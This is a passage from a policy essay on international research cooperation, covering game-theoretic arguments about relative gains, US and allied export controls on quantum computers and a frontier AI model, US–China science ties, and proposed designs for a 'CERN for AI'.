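The three could sign a treaty that takes effect only if all of them join, which would make everyone's money necessary again. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, had a similar clause, which required at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered. But C may not believe the threat, because once it has refused, A and B would do better to drop the clause and build anyway. Even states that can make binding agreements may not escape this problem. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray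 and Vohra (2001) worked out which groups form when everyone has complete information and can sign enforceable contracts, and found that full cooperation comes about only in some cases.

Keeping part of the benefit for members is more dependable. If at least 3.33 of C's 8 comes from things only members get, such as contracts, jobs and a vote on what to build, C no longer gains by staying out. CERN works roughly like this, sharing its results freely but reserving its Council for members. Fixed shares also help. Barrett points out that states hold back partly from greed and partly from fear that they will pay, others won't, and the money will be lost. A formula such as CERN's, which sets each member's contribution in advance, deals with that fear.

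The campaign to eradicate smallpox shows that states can be slow to fund a shared project even when they would gain from it. The campaign took about $98 million in international assistance. The United States stood to save about $150 million a year once vaccination stopped, so it could have paid the whole international bill and recovered the money within a year after that. Voluntary contributions still came in slowly, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett attributes some of this to free riding, but more to governments that did not understand how much they would save.

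### How much do relative gains matter?

Critics of Grieco began with his formula. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that it is less strict than Grieco's verbal account, in which a state turns down any arrangement that it expects to benefit its partner more. By that rule, A should refuse even the basic project, where A gains 3 and B gains 4, but under the formula A accepts. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 while its partner gains 60, and with *k* at 0.7 the state still comes out slightly ahead and cooperates.

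Lieshout's better objection is that Grieco ignored what happens if the state refuses. The table assumes that when A refuses the applied project, nobody builds it. Suppose B finds another partner on the same terms and keeps the results from A. B still gains 4 and A gains nothing, so A's *U* is 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2, which is worse than the −0.5 it would get by joining. A state that worries about falling behind can therefore have a strong reason to join a project that favours its rival, if the rival can go ahead without it.

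Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. A deal that puts A behind B also puts A ahead of the states outside it. Suppose A compares its gain with the average gain of all other states. If A and B share the applied project and C gets nothing, B and C gain 2 on average. A's *U* is then 1 − 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so the project it refused before is now worth joining.

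This works only if C gets nothing. Suppose A and B publish their results, which are worth 6 to C even though it paid none of the cost. The others now gain 5 on average, and A's *U* drops to 1 − 0.5 × (5 − 1) = −1, lower than when A compared itself only with B. Snidal's argument therefore applies much better to a club that keeps its results than to a scientific commons. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, also argues that Snidal's conclusion fails for public goods with many states.

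Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argued that Snidal's conclusion rests on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. Snidal had already allowed that relative gains could still shape cooperation when a few states dominate. That exception applies to much of AI. If the United States lost ground to China, it would take little comfort from moving ahead of forty countries with no frontier developer.

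Grieco assumed that states want to avoid gaining less than their partners. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead modelled states that care only about their own gains, and traced their concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, chiefly whether a state can gain by using force. If an attacker would lose more from war than it gained, a partner's larger gain is harmless. If war would benefit the attacker, the partner may use its larger gain to attack, and a state that cares only about its own gains will refuse the deal.

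The applied project can be recalculated this way without *k*. A gains 1 from sharing. Suppose B's extra gain makes B 15 percentage points more likely to later take something worth 10 from A. A's expected loss is then 1.5, so its net result is −0.5, as in the table. If B is only 5 points more likely to do so, A's expected loss is 0.5, which is less than its gain, so it should join.

Powell's version is more useful for designing a research institute. It is easier to ask whether a partner could turn a particular result into force or coercion, and how soon, than to know how much a government minds being outdone in general. A partner might be able to use a model that finds software flaws in this way within hours, but could not use a measurement of the Higgs boson this way in the foreseeable future.

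Even friendly states will argue over how to divide some things. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which recommends Powell's work, points out that when a good is divided, a larger share for one party always leaves less for the others. Members of a shared computing centre would face this problem when they scheduled computing time.

### One willing state or a coalition?

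In Barrett's account of global public goods, some goods, such as a collider, are all or nothing. The country that would benefit most has reason enough to pay for such a good alone if its benefit exceeds the whole cost. If no single country's benefit is that large but their combined benefit is, countries need a coalition to fund it.

The basic project is in the second group because its cost of 10 is more than B's benefit of 9 but less than the combined benefit of 17. If B's benefit were 12, B would build the project alone and gain 2. If B also published the results, A would get its benefit of 8 without signing an agreement.

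Barrett uses the polio vaccine as an example of one country's effort being enough. The United States developed it for its own use, and the rest of the world then adopted it, although a private American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research rather than the government. After the war, the United States was often able to act alone. Its government could fund research at far higher levels than any other, as Lynn and Salzman recall in *Collaborative Advantage*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Barrett's examples of coalitions are CERN and ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor.

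Barrett thinks countries will probably form a coalition when one is necessary and worthwhile, as long as they can coordinate their contributions. CERN and ITER support this view but slightly overstate the case for it, because both are projects that found partners. The United States also sought foreign money for the Superconducting Super Collider and got very little.

AI fits this scheme awkwardly. The United States and China each have companies that build frontier models without another state's help, so the research gets done. But one builder is enough for everyone else only if it publishes its work. Once a vaccine's formula is public, any competent manufacturer can make it, whereas an AI developer can keep its model's weights private and sell access. Other countries then have to buy access, accept whatever weights a developer chooses to release, or pay for a model of their own. For most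 middle powers, building a model alone would cost more than it was worth, which is Barrett's case for a coalition.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats each state as the owner of its research. In AI, and increasingly in quantum computing, companies own the most valuable results. A government that wants to share them has to buy them, persuade the owner or force it. Companies have reason to doubt that governments will keep to the terms they agree. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and the company cut its price sharply. Barrett uses the case to show how hard it is for a government to make a believable promise to a firm that invests in research. A company that put its best model into an international institute would be relying on similar promises from several governments.

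Several bodies with different interests also shape each state's decision. A's science ministry may focus on the 8 that A would get, while its finance ministry focuses on the 5 that A would have to pay. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 after funding it for years, and no change in *k* explains that. A region may support a bad project because it expects to host the laboratory, and a national laboratory may oppose a good project because it fears for its own budget.

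The model's largest omission is probably uncertainty. It gives every project a known value, but nobody can say in advance which research will matter. The applied project, for example, might still be worth 6 to A but have a 90% chance of being worth 5 to B and a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough worth 45 to B. Its average value to B is still 9, and A's average *U* is still −0.5. But in nine cases out of ten, B only breaks even, A gains 1, and A's *U* is 1.5. A's average is negative only because of the tenth case, in which B gains 40.

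State A would share its ordinary results if it could wait until a breakthrough came to decide whether to share that too. States do ask for this kind of protection. Even CERN's Convention gives members a right to withhold security-sensitive information. In a field where breakthroughs are more likely and more useful to a rival, members would want to use that right much more often, probably on the results their partners most wanted to see.

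## How have governments restricted AI and quantum research?

Governments have usually restricted access to AI and quantum tools and products, and have rarely forbidden scientists to study either field. The restrictions determine which countries can buy a quantum computer, which institutes can join a grant, and which people can log in to a model. The United States imposed the most consequential measures from 2024 to 2026. Its allies adopted matching quantum controls, some before the United States did, and China has its own restrictions.

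### Quantum computers with 34 qubits or more

On 6 September 2024 the United States began requiring export licences for advanced quantum computers and for many of the parts, materials and programs that go into them. In *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, warned of technologies that threaten national security in the wrong hands.

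Whether a machine needs a licence depends on how many qubits it has and how often it makes mistakes. The test operation is the controlled-NOT, or C-NOT, which flips one qubit depending on the state of another. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, gives these thresholds:

| Working qubits | Controls apply if the C-NOT error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
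| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A 150-qubit quantum computer that gets one operation in 500 wrong can be exported freely, but it needs a licence if its error rate falls to one in 1,000. Annealers, a separate type of quantum computer used mostly for optimisation problems, are exempt.

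A 34-qubit machine cannot break codes. Describing its state takes 2³⁴ amplitudes, about 17 billion, which fit in the memory of a large ordinary server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explained its rule in terms of future machines. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to enlarge than a big one with poor qubits, so the rule controls small machines only if they are very accurate. It controls larger machines even if they make more errors, because they have qubits to spare for correcting them. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08% on two-qubit operations. It falls just outside the 2024 thresholds and would fall inside them with two more qubits of the same quality.

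The controls on components affect ordinary laboratories more. Many types of qubit work only near absolute zero, and the rule covers powerful refrigerators that can keep them at a tenth of a degree above it. The bureau said that basic researchers tend to use the weakest refrigerators and builders of large computers the strongest, but conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut".

Published findings remain free of export controls, in keeping with the NSDD-189 policy on fundamental research, but sending a controlled processor to a colleague in Beijing requires a licence. The bureau presumes it will refuse applications for China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries and approve those for most allies. It decides the rest case by case.

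### Agreement without Russia

Governments would normally have negotiated these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, including Russia, that coordinates export rules for arms and dual-use goods by consensus. Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU updates dual-use control list*. Other members have responded by coordinating controls outside the arrangement. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) lists Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Italy among the partners in what officials called the "Wassenaar Minus One" group. *New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that several countries had already adopted the same 34-qubit threshold and would not explain the science behind it.

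The United States waives its licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists 14 foreign countries that qualified for quantum computers by 2 December 2024, including Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Only six qualified for the refrigerators. Japan was not among them, so American companies still needed a licence to ship refrigerators there.

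Export controls also varied within the European Union, because several member states had written their own lists. In November 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers to the common EU list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains that the update includes items that member states endorsed but that the international regimes could not agree on unanimously. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025), another law firm's briefing, warned companies that some of their research and development might fall under export control for the first time.

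### Foreign scientists in American laboratories

When an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. The bureau could have required a licence for every Chinese, Russian or Iranian scientist who worked with controlled quantum technology in the United States, but it decided that this would be "devastating to the continued progress of future developments" in the field. More than half of American degrees related to quantum science go to temporary residents, and companies around the world were already competing for too few specialists.

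The bureau issued a general licence instead. Employers can share the technology with these scientists but must report every year what they shared and with whom, and must tell the bureau within 30 days if one of the scientists leaves. The licence does not cover people on government blacklists. It also excludes scientists whose employer is headquartered in one of the listed countries, according to Zhang (2024), in *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers*.

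Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, told Zhang that the agency was keeping the status quo while it gathered information, almost certainly to decide later whether to tighten the rule. Quantum consultant Carl Williams thought the outcome was good news compared with what might have happened, but expected small companies without export lawyers to struggle with the reports. Kate Timmerman, who runs the Chicago Quantum Exchange, thought officials had deliberately avoided obstructing research, including work with foreign partners. All three spoke in the rule's first month, so their comments are informed forecasts, not evidence of the rule's effects.

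### Europe's quantum grants

The European Union has also restricted who may do quantum research with its money. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, is worth about €95 billion over seven years, and non-EU countries can pay to join as associates. The 2021 regulation that created the programme allows the Commission to limit particular calls for proposals to member states, or to member states and selected other countries, to protect the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security.

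A draft from that year would have used this power to keep Britain, Switzerland and Israel, all full members of CERN, out of quantum and space projects. Researchers and several member states protested, and the final terms allowed associated countries to take part if they gave suitable assurances. Companies based in the EU can also be restricted if their owners are in an ineligible country. Organisations in China cannot take part in Horizon Europe's innovation actions, the projects closest to the market, in any subject.

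"Autonomy" is a broader ground for exclusion than security, because it can justify excluding a friendly country whose scientists pose no threat if Europe wants to be able to build the technology alone. The effect on research is hard to measure, since there is no record of the proposals that excluded groups would have written. Britain and Switzerland were also outside the whole programme for part of this period because of wider disputes with the EU, so the security rules do not account for all of their missing quantum projects.

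### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models that people were already using. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards to prevent uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude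 Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but its order gave no details of the threat. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

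On 26 June the department let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. By then, OpenAI had changed its plans for its new GPT-5.6 model, which, at the government's request, it first released only to partners that the administration had approved.

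The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If a jailbreak really did give the public the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, it was worth going a few weeks without the model to allow time to check. But nationality was a poor measure of risk, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The order also affected people who were helping with security. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order's terms barred its British staff from using the model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) offers the plausible explanation that officials had a domestic worry about cybersecurity and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. The episode prompted several writers, including Leicht, to consider a frontier model that middle powers would own together.

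In 2024 the Commerce Department decided that even requiring licences for Chinese and Russian staff would do too much damage to quantum research. But less than two years later it barred Canadians and Japanese from using an AI model. An international laboratory that relied on the model would have lost access the same evening.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography. The companies' models had become very good at the kind of mathematics that encryption relies on. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a somewhat narrower request that would let small, clearly defined teams continue if they coordinated closely with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's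 National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a discovery, which he called "new" and "valid", but said there was no immediate danger.

On 5 December, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI issued a rare joint statement after independently finding weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in research. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

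Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern cryptography, made a similar case that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. Goldwasser wanted researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The companies have a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is more persuasive because Goldwasser agrees and because two competing companies each found weaknesses independently.

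The argument is stronger against stopping research than against keeping some of its results secret. Suppose a hostile state will find a weakness in one year, and replacing the affected encryption takes three years. If American researchers stop looking, the hostile state still finds the weakness, and the defenders start replacing the encryption late. If the researchers find it now and tell engineers what to replace without publishing the attack, the defenders get a year's head start. If the hostile state would need ten years, secrecy could protect everyone until the encryption was replaced. The value of secrecy therefore depends largely on how far behind other states are, which outsiders cannot judge.

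The NSA's request falls between a halt and this sort of secrecy, and in some ways resembles a publication review. A small team leaks less but may also discover less. The NSA, which would supervise the team, has mixed interests because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones.

### What the United States and China still share

The United States and China have continued to allow limited scientific cooperation. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and their successors renewed it roughly every five years. Critics in Congress came to see it as a way for China to acquire American technology. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and on 13 December the two governments extended it for five years, backdated to August.

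The renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing. It also adds terms on researchers' safety and the fair exchange of data. Health research can still continue under it, such as an earlier large trial in China that showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects. The agreement governs cooperation between government agencies, so it does not stop an American university from working with a Chinese one on quantum physics. But neither government has to support such a project, and a university that wants to avoid trouble may take the exclusion as a warning.

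The dividing line is where one would expect it if each country were concerned about relative gains, since neither can easily turn a better influenza vaccine into a weapon.

China also restricts travel by its own AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had come, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported around the same time that some employees of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had to hand over their passports.

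China also restricts access to data and technology. Foreign scientists may not collect human genetic samples there on their own and need a Chinese partner to study them. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The American measures did not restrict published research. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

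### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

By late 2026 governments were also under pressure to choose between two groups. One was Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counted 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in late June after France initially objected. The other was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, though Kazakhstan joined both groups.

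In August Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 governments that had signed a related American statement on AI. According to the draft, a country that signs the Pax Silica declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings notes that the draft does not mention China and could also cover a project among American allies. A shared AI laboratory for Europe, Japan and Canada might count as duplicative if the US government disliked it.

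Neither Pax Silica nor the organisation China proposed in 2025 appears to do joint research. Pax Silica coordinates investment and supply, which could help a member get chips for a laboratory. China emphasised common rules for AI and help for developing countries when it proposed its organisation. Neither group has anything like CERN's shared machine or its duty to publish. They matter to science indirectly, because some members might have promised to stay out of a research institute that included countries from both groups.

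### Are the restrictions worth their cost?

Export controls are easiest to justify on security grounds for quantum computers. A machine that could break current encryption would do serious harm, no such machine is on the market yet, and few companies make the best components. If controls delay a rival by even two or three years, banks and governments have longer to replace their encryption. A delay is more likely when allies coordinate their controls, because a buyer turned away by an American company can't order from a Finnish one instead.

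It is much harder to say whether the controls have caused any delay. Chinese physicists published results from a 105-qubit processor in March 2025, six months after the American rule, and Chinese companies make their own quantum refrigerators. The processor's error rate of about 0.4% would be too high for the American rule to cover it, so the rule might still be delaying better processors. It might also be giving Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought from foreign competitors.

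There is better evidence on how restrictions harm science, though most of it concerns investigations of people rather than export controls. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to prosecutions of several academics. The same year, the National Institutes of Health began to investigate scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The first group became less productive after the investigations began, especially when measured by citations. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2023) found that the quality of work by Chinese researchers who had American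 co-authors also suffered.

*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities, found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with worries may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, the results suggest that a policy meant to keep knowledge in the United States gave some researchers a reason to leave.

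These studies suggest that restrictions on people harm science more than restrictions on equipment do. A scientist who can't buy a refrigerator can still publish, change jobs and take on students, but one who comes under suspicion because of nationality may drop a whole line of work, including parts that nobody wanted to restrict. The quantum rule was fairly well designed by this standard, because it has published thresholds and places few restrictions on journals or foreign staff. The Fable 5 order had neither of these merits, although it lasted less than three weeks.

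The quantum rule's main weakness is that the bureau can easily withdraw the general licence that protects foreign staff. When it issued the licence, it asked companies and universities how withdrawal would affect them, including how many of their people would need individual permission and whether they would move their research abroad. A Chinese doctoral student choosing between Chicago and Zurich has to guess whether the licence will still be in force several years later.

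## What would a worldwide "CERN for AI" do?

The Fable 5 order gave people outside the United States a reason to want an AI laboratory that no single government could switch off. Not every "CERN for AI" would meet that need, because since 2017 people have used the phrase for a project to teach computers to read, a safety laboratory, a supplier of computing power, and a single organisation that would build the most powerful models on everyone's behalf.

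### From machine reading to the final steps

According to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), the psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus told a summit in Geneva in June 2017 that he expected world-changing AI to need a huge collaboration across disciplines, and he suggested nearby CERN as a model. In a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, he argued that university labs were too small for the work. A machine that reads has to parse sentences, connect them to other knowledge and infer what the writer left unsaid, and each of these tasks could occupy one lab for a lifetime. Companies had the resources but preferred narrow, profitable problems such as placing advertisements. Even OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, was tiny beside CERN. Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the resulting AI as a public good.

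Companies have since built models that read well without an international mission. In autumn 2023 Marcus revived the idea, this time for AI safety. (He remembered the 2017 proposal as being about medicine, but the article mentioned medicine only as a possible later use of reading machines.) He still argued that some problems are too complex for one lab and not profitable enough for large companies. The argument about profit has held up better than the one about complexity. A company can sell a model that reads, but it earns much less from a safety method that it publishes for competitors to copy.

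In Brussels, "CERN for AI" came to stand for European capacity, and one plan, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke instead of a worldwide effort at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed. He said he thought so, and described an equivalent of CERN where the world's best minds would together take the final steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what people want from it. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". The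 journalist Robert Wright, whose newsletter the post quotes, remarked that it was easy for Hassabis to say he would support a pause, since nobody expected the other companies to agree.

Marcus's institute would have done research that companies neglected. Hassabis described one that would take over the work companies compete hardest to do, which would require much more of them.

### Sorting the proposals

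*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), by the research organisation RAND, reviews CERN's history and identifies five concepts that capture what different writers mean by a CERN for AI. It proposes assessing each concept with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that covers rivalry among existing firms, the threat of newcomers, the power of suppliers, the power of customers, and the availability of substitutes. RAND offers this as a way to compare the concepts' value and understand what would make each one hard to set up.

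Strategists normally use the five forces to judge how profitable an industry can be. Colvin (2025) applied them to OpenAI and Google in Fortune, rating the threat from newcomers as weak because entry is so expensive, and both rivalry and the power of suppliers, especially chip makers, as strong. A public institute would have to buy chips from the same suppliers. If it also needed the AI companies' models, those companies would be its suppliers too, and it would have few alternatives if they refused.

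Porter's test needs care when it is applied to a public organisation. A business does best when it has weak rivals, no new competitors and customers with nowhere else to go. An international AI project in that position would score very well on the test, but many people would find it alarming for the same reasons.

### Five designs

Writers have described at least five kinds of institution in enough detail to compare. This grouping is separate from RAND's. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe two of the five in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Duncan Snidal, who criticized Grieco's position on relative gains.

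Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project, a laboratory modelled on CERN and ITER. It would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models to work out how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. They expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, and do not insist on a treaty. In the long run they want broad membership, so that other countries recognise its findings. The project would publish what it learned about safety, while members could jointly own other inventions or license them cheaply. Chatham House says such a laboratory could produce tests of how robust a model is, tools for auditors and datasets for measuring harmful bias, among other things.

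A second kind of institute would supply computing power to academics. This comes closest to CERN's practice of letting visiting researchers run their own experiments on a shared machine. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million, counting only the run's share of the chips' working life, and the cost of the cluster at about ten times that. No university could pay for this, and the costs were rising. An institute with a smaller cluster could still let academics study open-weight models and train modest ones of their own. Such a narrow institute has the advantage that it can start without anyone's permission, though the International Centre for Future Generations criticized earlier proposals for a CERN for AI for focusing too narrowly on science and academia.

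Some useful work needs hardly any computing. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes about fourteen resident scholars and $12 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the Brussels plan's yearly cost. Its precedent is the early work on nuclear strategy at RAND, where researchers and their associates took about fifteen years to develop ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability.

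The second design from Ho and colleagues, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would obtain advanced AI and spread access to it. Commercial models may work badly in a country's languages or cost too much there. The Collaborative could buy access from companies, pay them to develop what poorer countries need, or build systems itself. Precedents include Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for low-income countries, and the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which holds a reserve of reactor fuel for states that cannot get it elsewhere. The Collaborative could also offer access as a reward to states that accept stricter rules or limits on military AI. Access alone would do little for a country without reliable internet, trained people or local firms to use it. Ho and colleagues also doubt that the Collaborative would be a better use of development money than the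 alternatives.

The most ambitious plan with a step-by-step outline comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and another co-author of the 2023 paper. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes merging the leading AI efforts into one civilian project. Companies and governments would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree how to proceed. Only after that would they pool their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would share it with the world, mostly through remote access and weaker versions. The order matters because a project that pooled everyone's secrets before it was secure would be a prime target for thieves. According to Belfield, no AI company in September 2024 had security likely to stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a leading intelligence agency.

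The fifth design starts from a treaty that restricts AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances until developers can make them safely. States would cap the computation used to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses how such limits should end. It quotes one condition that Scher and colleagues set, a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original limits.

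| Design | Main task | Likely members | Access to frontier models | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Make AI reliable and harder to misuse | The US, Britain, companies and civil society first; more countries later | By agreement with companies | Little direct effect |
| Computing for academics | Run experiments that universities can't afford | Any states willing to pay | None needed; open-weight and smaller models | More independent researchers, but no new rival |
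| Frontier AI Collaborative | Obtain advanced AI and spread access | States, development funders and companies | Bought from companies or built in-house | A large customer, or a new developer |
| Merger of leading efforts | Build the most capable AI | The US, allies and leading companies first; China later | Members bring their own | Ends most rivalry at the frontier |
| Single monitored project | Resume development under a treaty | States that signed the treaty | The project alone may build them | A legal monopoly at the frontier |

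### The companies have the models

When CERN opened, no company owned a better accelerator, whereas companies now own the best AI models and the training data, and employ the people who know how to build such models. The chips are concentrated too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, analyses this kind of market by whether firms can keep control of the knowledge their innovations produce, and whether newcomers need infrastructure or skills that established firms can ration. Both conditions largely hold for an international institute that wants to study frontier models.

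This would affect the AI Safety Project most, because it would depend on the companies' consent. According to Ho and colleagues, a company would fear that a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, use its answers to train an imitation, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. These worries are about security as well as commerce, since a leak could put a dangerous model in the wrong hands.

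They reply that different research needs different access. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities, or try to break its safeguards, through much the same online connection that paying customers use. Those who study a model's internal workings do need the weights, but often not those of the latest model. A laboratory could therefore do a great deal with some form of structured access to a model one generation old. This argument is convincing for research on methods, but weaker for finding out what the newest model can do, which is often what governments most want to know.

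Companies sometimes give outsiders early access to models without an international laboratory's help, as Britain's tests of Fable 5 showed. An international laboratory could negotiate for many countries at once, and Chatham House points out that it could compare models from different companies, which no single company can do. But a laboratory that needs the companies' goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news about them. Chatham House suggests that a council like CERN's would help the laboratory resist capture. The council's equal votes would probably help against a large member state, but not much against a company that can stop supplying its model.

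The Frontier AI Collaborative would have more bargaining power because it would have money to spend. Gavi gets lower prices by promising drug companies a large market in advance, and the Collaborative could do the same with AI companies. However, it would usually buy access to AI systems, and a company that sells access can change the terms later.

Brundage proposes bringing the companies into the project. They might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, or for the prestige of leading an international project. Their commitments would start small and grow in steps. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that no company takes a large risk in one step. The parties could also sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did.

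This works well for computing power, because if the second company withdraws, the first can take back its 3% and has lost little. It does not work for know-how, because a company cannot take back a training technique it has explained to another, and trade secrets are much of what a merger would pool. The plan also leaves open who would profit from the results. Brundage admits that he did not fully develop this point, which investors would ask about first. Belfield estimates that simply buying the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars and expects companies to join willingly only if they can still make money from frontier AI.

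### Safety researchers far from the systems

A successful safety laboratory would also draw people away from AI companies. Ho et al. and Chatham House worry about this because researchers may do their best safety work where they can watch a model being built. Chatham House adds that even when companies publish a safety problem, outsiders hear about it late.

Suppose the leading companies employ 100 safety researchers. The new laboratory hires 30 of them, plus 50 mathematicians and physicists new to AI. The field grows by half, but the companies lose almost a third of the people who could object to a launch from inside. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the newcomers can do with older models and limited access, and nobody has good evidence on that.

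Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both an AI company and the shared laboratory, much as many CERN physicists also hold university posts. But company researchers, unlike university physicists, have trade secrets to protect, so each employer would want rules about what they could say at the other. This problem matters less for an academic computing centre, which is not meant to oversee the most advanced AI. A merger would largely remove it, since each company's safety experts would test the others' models as well as their own.

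### Speed and concentrated power

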